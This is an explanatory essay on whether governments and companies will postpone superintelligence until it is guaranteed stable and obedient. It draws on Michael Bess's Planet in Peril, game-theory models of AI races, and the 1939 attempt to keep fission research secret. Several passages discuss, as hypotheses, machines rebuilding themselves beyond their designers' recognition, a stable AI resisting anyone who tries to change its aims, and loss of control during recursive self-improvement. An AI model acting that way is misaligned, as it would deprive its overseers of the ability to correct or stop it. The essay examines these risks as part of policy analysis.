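# Whether Humanity Will Postpone Superintelligent Machines Until They Are Known to Be Safe

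## The question and the argument

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, and many people who think about such machines hold that nobody should, at least until there is good reason to believe that the machine will keep to its purposes and follow orders. Whether humanity will actually wait is a separate question, because a person can predict what governments, companies and scientists will do without deciding what they ought to do.

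In *Planet in Peril* (2022), Michael Bess, a historian of science and technology at Vanderbilt University, gives reasons to doubt that humanity will wait. He groups AI with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as one of four dangers to the whole planet, and asks why attempts to control such dangers have fallen short. The case for doubt rests on separate claims about rivalry, history and engineering, and one of them can be false even if the others are true.

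### Terms

The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023) quotes this passage and Good's advice to build such a machine early because human survival depended on it. Nate Soares, co-author of a 2025 book against building superintelligence, gave the political scientist Yascha Mounk a similar definition, "better than the best human at every mental task", but said the most likely result is that everyone dies.

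A system that outdid the best lawyers at law, the best chemists at chemistry and nearly all other specialists at their own work would meet either definition, while a chess program that beats every grandmaster falls well short. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a less capable machine, one that roughly matches a person in all areas.

A system is *stable* if it keeps the same aims and limits while it learns and acts and while people improve it. For example, if a bank forbids its AI system to move money without a human signature, a stable system still follows that rule after ten rounds of retraining, including rounds it designed. Bess, in the book's *Introduction* (2022), considers machines that refine their own software and hardware as they go, and asks what would prevent one from rebuilding itself until its designers could no longer recognise it.

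*Obedience* means doing what authorised people direct, including accepting correction and shutdown. For example, if an operator halts a job halfway, an obedient system stops even though finishing would have earned it a higher score. Few people want total obedience. Bess (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects that advanced machines will have to refuse certain human commands, which raises the question of who controls them. Stability does not guarantee obedience, since a machine with perfectly steady aims might for that reason resist anyone who tried to change them.

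A *guarantee* is assurance, obtained before building or release, that a system will be stable and obedient. It ranges in strength from test results to mathematical proof. Crash tests give a car maker some assurance, and a calculation from well-understood mechanics gives a bridge builder more. Bess suggests how much is enough with a story about a shady business deal in which the winner gets a million dollars and the loser dies along with the whole family. A person might accept if the odds of losing were one in a trillion, but most would refuse at one in 20. By that reasoning, a guarantee doesn't have to provide certainty, but it does have to show that disaster is very unlikely, which is hard to do by testing alone. A thousand independent trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about three in a thousand, at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

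Public debate often runs together several ways of holding a technology back.

| Policy | What it does | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | Keeps anyone from building the technology | A stated condition | No superintelligence until its makers can guarantee stability and obedience |
| Moratorium | Halts one kind of work, by agreement or declaration | A date or a condition | The halt that geneticists called in 1974 to certain gene-splicing experiments |
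| Pause | Halts work for a short time | Usually a date | No larger training runs for six months |
| Pacing | Slows progress without stopping it | A decision that the need has passed | A fixed wait between one model and a stronger one |
| Ban | Forbids the technology | Nothing, short of repeal | The 1972 convention against biological weapons |

Most of the recent proposals from inside the AI industry are for pacing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower releases of the most capable models but rejected a pause. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the idea "worth considering", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

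Pacing can also involve limited postponement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. The company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but listed drawbacks of using text prediction as a measure.

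### Bess's argument

Gathered from several chapters and put in order, the argument has four premises.

1. Superintelligent machines would give their makers great power.
2. Rivals who want such power find it hard to hold back, because each fears that another will get there first.
3. Nations have a poor record of joint restraint over dangerous technologies.
4. A guarantee of stability and obedience may never be available.

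Therefore, nobody should count on humanity to postpone superintelligence until it has such a guarantee.

Bess supports the first premise with the example of war, in which one nation's AI systems might take control of a rival's military and civilian infrastructure and win within minutes. Bess presents the second premise as a refrain heard whenever anyone tries to rein in a technology of this kind: if we do not build it, someone else will, and we will be at their mercy. Bess therefore expects nations and corporations to develop AI as fast as they can, "with only a secondary concern for caution and safety".

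In *The International Dimension*, Bess (2022) judges that the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and Ronald Reagan's missile shield of 1983 all fell far short of the need, chiefly because every nation still fends for itself. The missile shield differs from the other two because it was a plan to build a new defence, so its failure is little evidence of whether states can agree not to build something.

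The fourth premise, as worded above, goes further than Bess does. Bess calls it hard to guarantee that such inventions will function properly, and "well-nigh impossible" to keep AI reliably aligned with human interests while the present competition among nations and companies lasts. *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents* (Bess 2022) also describes a possible solution from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell would give a machine the single goal of satisfying human preferences but leave it permanently uncertain what those preferences are, which is meant to keep people in final control. If this design worked, the fourth premise would be false. The first three could still support the conclusion, since rivals in a hurry might not wait even ten years for a guarantee that was certain to come.

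Bess nevertheless rejects technological determinism, the belief that inventions arrive whether or not anyone chooses them, and writes in a summary of *Planet in Peril* that the future is "more open than people tend to think". One of the book's examples is the airliner. Aircraft speeds climbed so steeply up to 1945 that some writers expected hypersonic passenger travel by 2000, yet today's jets fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Concorde worked, but it cost too much to run. The example shows that people can leave a feasible technology undeveloped, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence because the airlines gave up something that lost them money.

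The forecast is therefore conditional on states and companies continuing to compete as they do now. In *The Other Path to 2100*, Bess (2022) sketches that future, in which the great powers are rivals and the instruments for managing the four dangers are "distressingly weak". Bess instead favours a gradually reformed United Nations, with 2150 as a speculative date for its maturity.

### What waiting would require

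People can accept the forecast that humanity won't wait whether or not they think waiting is wise. But widespread belief in the forecast makes it more likely to come true, because a government that expects its rivals to build superintelligent machines has less reason to hold off.

The claim that humanity will wait covers every actor capable of building a superintelligence, so a single exception makes it false. Suppose there are ten such actors and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. Real actors watch one another, so inspections and mutual reassurance can lead all of them to hold back, but fear can also lead all of them to build.

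Whether humanity waits depends a good deal on how many actors can build superintelligent machines. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two races, one among roughly a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, which is few enough for them to negotiate together. Bess expects the number of actors to grow. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find, whereas advanced AI will be much easier to make and hide once someone has solved the scientific problems. On that view, an agreement to wait gets harder to keep each year.

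The length of the wait depends on the fourth premise. Restraint has to last until safety is guaranteed, and if that never happens, the postponement becomes a permanent ban. Over a long wait, even a small risk each year adds up. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone abandons the postponement, restraint has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting a decade and about a 36 per cent chance of lasting half a century.

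People are also tempted to loosen a condition that stays unmet. A company or government can still say it is waiting while accepting a weaker guarantee, such as good test results instead of the proof it once wanted. Postponement could fail this way without any announcement, so the standard of proof that developers accept deserves as much attention as any open refusal to wait.

### Evidence for and against each premise

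The power premise would gain support if a lead in AI produced a military or economic advantage that the runner-up could not undo, and lose support if followers regularly caught up within months. Experts disagree about how much the winner would gain. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) leaves open whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive abilities. In the second case, the winner gains less, but more actors have to hold back.

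This premise is also in tension with the fourth. If nobody can make the machine obedient, its builder may gain no power from it, and a builder who fully believed that would have little reason to race. The argument works only if decision-makers think they can probably control the machine, or fear a rival's victory more than an accident of their own.

The evidence for racing comes from people who name a danger but carry on, citing their competitors as the reason. The 1,171 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Ferguson, writing in June 2026, saw no meaningful regulation of either race and little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. Evidence against racing would be a company or country that gave up a real lead at significant loss to itself, or an agreement that held while the temptation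 to break it grew.

The historical premise is easy to support with poorly chosen cases. A case tests restraint only if the technology was feasible, offered something to those who abandoned it, and was abandoned because of the danger. Concorde does not qualify because it was not abandoned for that reason. People also remember arsenals and broken treaties more readily than weapons that nobody built, which leave little evidence. A long list of failures would still support the premise, but a few bans that held despite strong temptation would weaken it out of proportion to their number.

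The claim that a safety guarantee "may never be available" is modest, and failed attempts to find one cannot prove that it never will be. A proof that no guarantee is possible would settle the question, while a method that kept working on systems much more capable than those its inventors had tested it on would be strong evidence that one is possible. For a forecast, whether a guarantee arrives before the first superintelligence matters more than whether one is ever found, because a guarantee found five years afterwards would be too late to wait for.

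### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

In 2022 Bess wrote that AI posed no existential danger at the time and that its worst effect for a decade or two would be lost jobs. Bess expected general-purpose machines with a broad range of human abilities in three to five decades. Several of the people building AI now expect them much sooner. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI would come within two to three years, after saying three to five earlier in the year. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Legg said in September that it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived. Hassabis and Legg are two of the three directors of the DeepMind Institute, a forum for debate on AGI, and the directors wrote in its launch essay that they expected the remaining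 gaps to close "soon".

Outside forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May, for a demanding kind of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047. On the same assumption, the experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Combined with the 80 per cent figure, this gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

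Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Hassabis's AGI need not be cheap or on sale. Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The panel's own answers show the same lag. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Good short-range forecasts of software skill make it hard to treat 2050 as a safe planning date, though they do not prove anyone right about AGI.

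The dates could move again if AI takes over the work of improving AI, the loop that Good described. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes this as already under way, with AI systems automating more and more of the work of building their successors. The company proposed to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its computing power goes. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

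Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the process has gone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to interpret it. A company's promise to stop at a threshold does little good if nobody outside the company can tell when it is getting close. And if Hassabis is even roughly right about the date, any restraint will have to come from institutions that exist now or that governments can set up within a few years, more than a century before Bess's reformed United Nations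 is due.

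## Why rivals race

Bess's second premise is that rivals find it hard to hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two possible explanations. Each side may gain by racing even when it knows that the other will wait, or each may prefer to wait but not trust its rival to do the same. An agreement to postpone superintelligence has much better prospects if distrust is the only obstacle.

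### Two dilemmas

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, which two mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND devised in 1950, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both betray. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the version that advocates of an AI race have in mind. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

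| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by waiting. A therefore races either way, and so does B, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by waiting. Mutual racing is the only *stable outcome* (a Nash equilibrium), meaning one where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

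In a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that the other will help will settle for catching a rabbit alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, and illustrates it with these payoffs.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
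| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does better by waiting if B waits and by racing if B races, so mutual waiting and mutual racing are both stable. With these payoffs, A should wait if it thinks the chance that B will wait is above one in nine. That low threshold depends on the payoff of 10 for mutual waiting, which is only illustrative.

Mutual racing is stable in both games, so nobody can tell which one people are playing just by watching them race. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can. The horses may hold either treasure or soldiers, so seeing a neighbour haul one in is a poor reason to do the same.

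### How rivals cut corners

Real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

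A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill counts. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

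Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. Extra teams increase the risk because each team is less likely to win and so benefits less from its own precautions.

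If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable one always wins, but its safety level is limited by its lead *d* over the runner-up. It chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. The winner's safety level therefore approaches zero as the top two teams become evenly matched.

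With µ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge usually raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to gamble that an ignorant team lacks. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, however, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the best of many teams is rarely weak. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. And when enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

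This result complicates inspections, which may reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence while checking what it is doing. But the result concerns teams that have already decided to build. In a trust dilemma, learning that a rival is keeping its promise to wait makes waiting easier. Inspections would therefore ideally report whether a rival is complying and reveal as little as possible about how advanced its work is.

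### When waiting pays

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team must build and that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races has safety level *s* = 0.85, meaning that if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses has *s* = 1. If both pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, but does so safely, so pausing here means postponing superintelligence until it is completely safe.

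| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The leader's lead in capability over the laggard |
| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| C | The cost of catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty; the higher it is, the less a lead decides who wins |
| *s* | The chance that the winner avoids catastrophe |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both sides. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

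P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − *s*)/σ. State *i*'s expected utility against state *j* is

EU = Pr(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)C] + Pr(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)C].

Setting the value of pausing equal to the value of racing gives four thresholds for C. A state prefers to pause when C is at least the threshold in its cell.

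| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | W/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | *s*W/(1 − *s*) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| **Laggard** | W/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1 | *s*W/(1 − *s*) × (exp(B) − 1) × P − 1 |

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The thresholds are 1.59 if the rival pauses and 8.86 if it races. The next table shows one state's expected utility at three values of C.

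| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Both race, or both pause |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When C is below about 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma and only racing is stable. Roussel and colleagues call this world *Preemption*. In *Trust*, where C is between 1.6 and 8.9, racing and pausing are both stable. In *Safe Harmony*, where C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

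A fourth world, *Subversion*, appears when one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice, and 62 per cent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. Once C passes about 1.35, the leader therefore pauses whatever the laggard does. Racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chances from 12 to 38 per cent, so the laggard keeps racing until C passes about 3.6. Between these two values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, both pause without having to trust each other to do so.

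The scale of C is easier to judge as a gamble. With W = 1, a state that puts C at 1.6 would accept a 38 per cent chance of catastrophe, with victory otherwise, to escape certain defeat. At 8.9 it would accept about 10 per cent. A government that equates catastrophe with human extinction might well refuse either bet, which would put it in Safe Harmony. Restraint is easier still under other settings. If the winner's advantage drops to 0.7, the thresholds at parity fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ rises to 0.2, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives less advantage.

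### What the model leaves out

The assumption that most favours restraint is that pausing brings complete safety, which may not be attainable. If pausing carries the same handicap but cuts the risk from 15 per cent to only 5, the thresholds at parity rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to 2.7 and 14. If it cuts the risk only to 10 per cent, they rise to 6 and 29. States that expect waiting to add little safety will race even when they greatly fear catastrophe.

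People disagree about how much safety a delay would bring. Advocates of racing say that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as research assistants, so slowing the industry would also slow their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more dangerous one replaces it. They add that a test showing a system to be unsafe is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. This is a good argument for going slowly but a weaker one for stopping altogether, because it relies on having new systems to learn from.

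Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas somebody always does. A real chance that nobody can build it would lower the value of racing, but it would also make the danger seem more remote. They acknowledge other simplifications: the states choose only once, each knows the size of the lead, and a loser never builds superintelligence later.

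Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat time more realistically. In their model, two equally matched countries develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

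(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*,

and in a trust dilemma when *c* is larger. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the left side is 2.4, so the countries can agree to go slowly only if they put the shared cost above that.

This model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony. It assumes that one accelerating country creates all the danger, so a second adds none by joining in, and racing is always the best reply to racing. The modellers list this assumption among their limitations. A country has some reason to hold back while its rival races if joining in would make disaster more likely, but almost none if one reckless developer is enough to doom everyone.

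When the game repeats, income along the way matters too. Suppose AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. Let R be what a country earns in such a round if both keep to the baseline, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. If countries fix their pace at the start, going slowly is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*] < R − F.

With the numbers above and a shared cost *c* of 1, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, the slow pace has to earn only 0.16 more per round than breaking away. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 1.4 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI looks closer, unless *c* is above 2.4, in which case it gets easier. In practice F may well exceed R, since a company that releases better models sooner can expect more customers. Then even a shared cost somewhat above 2.4 might not be enough to keep the countries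 at the slower pace.

Countries can also threaten to punish a breach by accelerating permanently, a threat that sustains cooperation in many repeated games. Here it works while AGI is still far off, provided each side can detect a breach. The threat is much weaker near the end, because a country that breaks away and succeeds no longer has to fear punishment. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also suggests that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

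### How much the winner gains

A large W makes all these games harder to escape, and the case for racing depends on W being close to 1. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes the central claim, that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AI systems take over AI research, so a short lead in time becomes a huge lead in capability. The leader turns that into economic growth, new weapons and perhaps a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces. He concludes that any arms control agreement would be very unstable, because each side could break out of it so quickly. The writer Hunter Ash adds that the example of nuclear deterrence should not reassure us. A country can build a bomb without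 using it, but on Ash's account building AGI and using it are the same act, so the loser has no chance to retaliate.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is enough superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would confer one. They argue that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with today's systems but not one that is a single generation behind. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that armies are slow to turn such advances into dominance. Military strength also depends on manufacturing weapons in large numbers.

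Followers can also catch up by training their own systems on the answers of a leader's model, or by stealing the model. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rated AI companies' security at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale whose top level would keep out the most capable states. A rival that can neither copy nor steal the model might turn to sabotage or missile strikes.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but are less sure. They borrow a comparison that likens people predicting how a superintelligence might defeat them to gorillas trying to work out how humans might do so.

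Most of these replies are weaker if AI speeds up AI research enough. A thief who steals a six-month-old model gains little if the leader has since moved ten generations ahead, and the leader's AI might also close the security holes. But the faster AI speeds up research, the less chance people have to check what they are building. Katzke and Futerman object to the whole case for racing on these grounds. They argue that only a sudden leap in capability could give one state decisive military power, and that loss of control is most likely during such a leap. A machine strong enough to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat the state that built it.

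Although the objection makes winning less attractive, states still have reason to fear losing. A government may doubt that anyone will gain decisive power and still refuse to give a rival even a 10 per cent chance of it. The fact that a lead invites attack is not reassuring either. Katzke and Futerman expect a state that fears defeat to consider a limited strike on its rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, though they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

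### How much trust waiting needs

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a state might knowingly risk extinction. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build it. But if they could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent, waiting would be safer.

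Ash holds that an agreement could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 per cent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* includes a calculation of when that is true. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control, and suppose doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good. If neither side builds, both get nothing. A state that builds alone gains on average only if (1 − *q*) is greater than *qk*, so the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust dilemma at

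*q* = 1/(1 + *k*).

Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the figure is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The formula omits the harm of losing the race because a state cannot lose to a rival that is waiting.

How bad losing would be matters again once a state doubts that its rival will wait. At the crossover, each side has to be certain that the other will wait. Suppose instead that *q* is 10 per cent and *k* is 20. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should wait when it puts the chance that its rival will wait above 45 per cent. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 62 per cent. With five rivals acting independently, a state needs about 85 per cent confidence in each to reach even a 45 per cent chance that all of them will wait. So Aschenbrenner's fear of defeat can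 wreck an agreement even if it does not create a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman go too far when they say that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would lead both superpowers to prefer restraint. By the formula above, a 2 per cent chance of doom makes restraint the better choice only if doom is at least 49 times as bad as winning is good. But they do add the danger that a democracy that won the race could stop being a democracy, because those who controlled a superintelligence would hold decisive power at home as well as abroad.

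Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing by revising their own payoff table. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because decisive power is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than waiting. If the rival waits, both choices yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and waiting yields 0. A state with any doubt that its rival will wait should therefore race. To break the tie, they appeal to the extra benefits of cooperation and the threat of sabotage. It would be simpler to lower the lone racer's payoff as well, to reflect the danger of losing control.

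Their other argument, which does not depend on the table, is that a country that starts racing may convince its rival that it must race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way in 2025, and Rendall and colleagues did not think China was yet determined to race in October 2026. If they are right, a country that races now would be starting the race.

### Whose interests count

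All these models treat a state as a single actor that weighs the national interest, but the people who decide may have different payoffs. Katja Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. A leader who faces an election within four years may discount a danger ten years away. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that a superintelligence might cure ageing, so for an older leader a long delay could mean death. Concentrated power, which Katzke and Futerman count as a danger to the state, could appeal to the few people who would hold it. Each of these motives lowers C or raises W for the decision-maker, even if the country would be better off waiting.

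Governments' beliefs about C also matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues think perceived C is rising. They point to a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity, a letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries voiced concern about catastrophic risks. This is fairly weak evidence about what a government would give up, since signing a declaration requires little sacrifice. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies kept developing AI. Both dilemmas predict this, though it would also fit a belief that the danger is real but small. A government that expected the same speed advantage from racing but put the risk at 5 per cent instead of 15 would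 need a C of about 6.8, not 1.6, before it joined even a mutual pause.

Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government that believes in the prize but not the danger is especially hard to restrain. Suppose there are two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. One government is sceptical and puts C at 1, while the other is worried and puts it at 4. The sceptical government races whatever its rival does. The worried government would have kept to a mutual pause, but because its rival will race, it does better to race too. It would hold back alone only if it put C above 8.9.

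## Nuclear weapons, 1939–1963

Between 1939 and 1963, physicists and governments several times faced the choice that these models describe, and archives in several countries now show much of what each side believed about the other. Nuclear history contains far more examples of governments accepting limits on existing weapons than of governments holding back before anyone had built one. Postponing superintelligence would require the latter kind of restraint, so the early decisions matter most here.

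### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In January 1939 physicists in America learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. If each split released enough neutrons, these would split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and the uranium might explode. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had been worrying about such a reaction for over five years. He wanted nuclear physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately and publish nothing that could help anyone make a bomb.

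Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. In March, days after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who then asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back Columbia's papers. By early April, two prominent British physicists, a competing group in Washington and, with some doubts, Niels Bohr had agreed to cooperate.

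The plan still needed the cooperation of Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris. His team had already published that fission releases neutrons, but not how many, and a chain reaction depends on the number. Szilard's circle sent a telegram asking the team to submit papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made each discovery first, but to delay printing. About a week later Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish.

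Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away at best. They were right about the only kind of bomb anyone then had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. They doubted that everyone would keep the pact, which was unprecedented and, as far as they knew, proposed by two refugees. They also feared they would lose funding for nuclear power if they published second. They expected privately circulated copies of papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and a mistaken American press release had convinced them that the main result was already public.

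The French team assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the same experiment, but only Columbia was. Weart suggests that the French might have taken Szilard's plan for secrecy more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had proposed it. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie in February about his own fission work but did not mention secrecy. Distrust therefore did much to defeat the plan, as in a trust dilemma, though the French also thought the danger was smaller than Szilard did.

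On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published the team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research.

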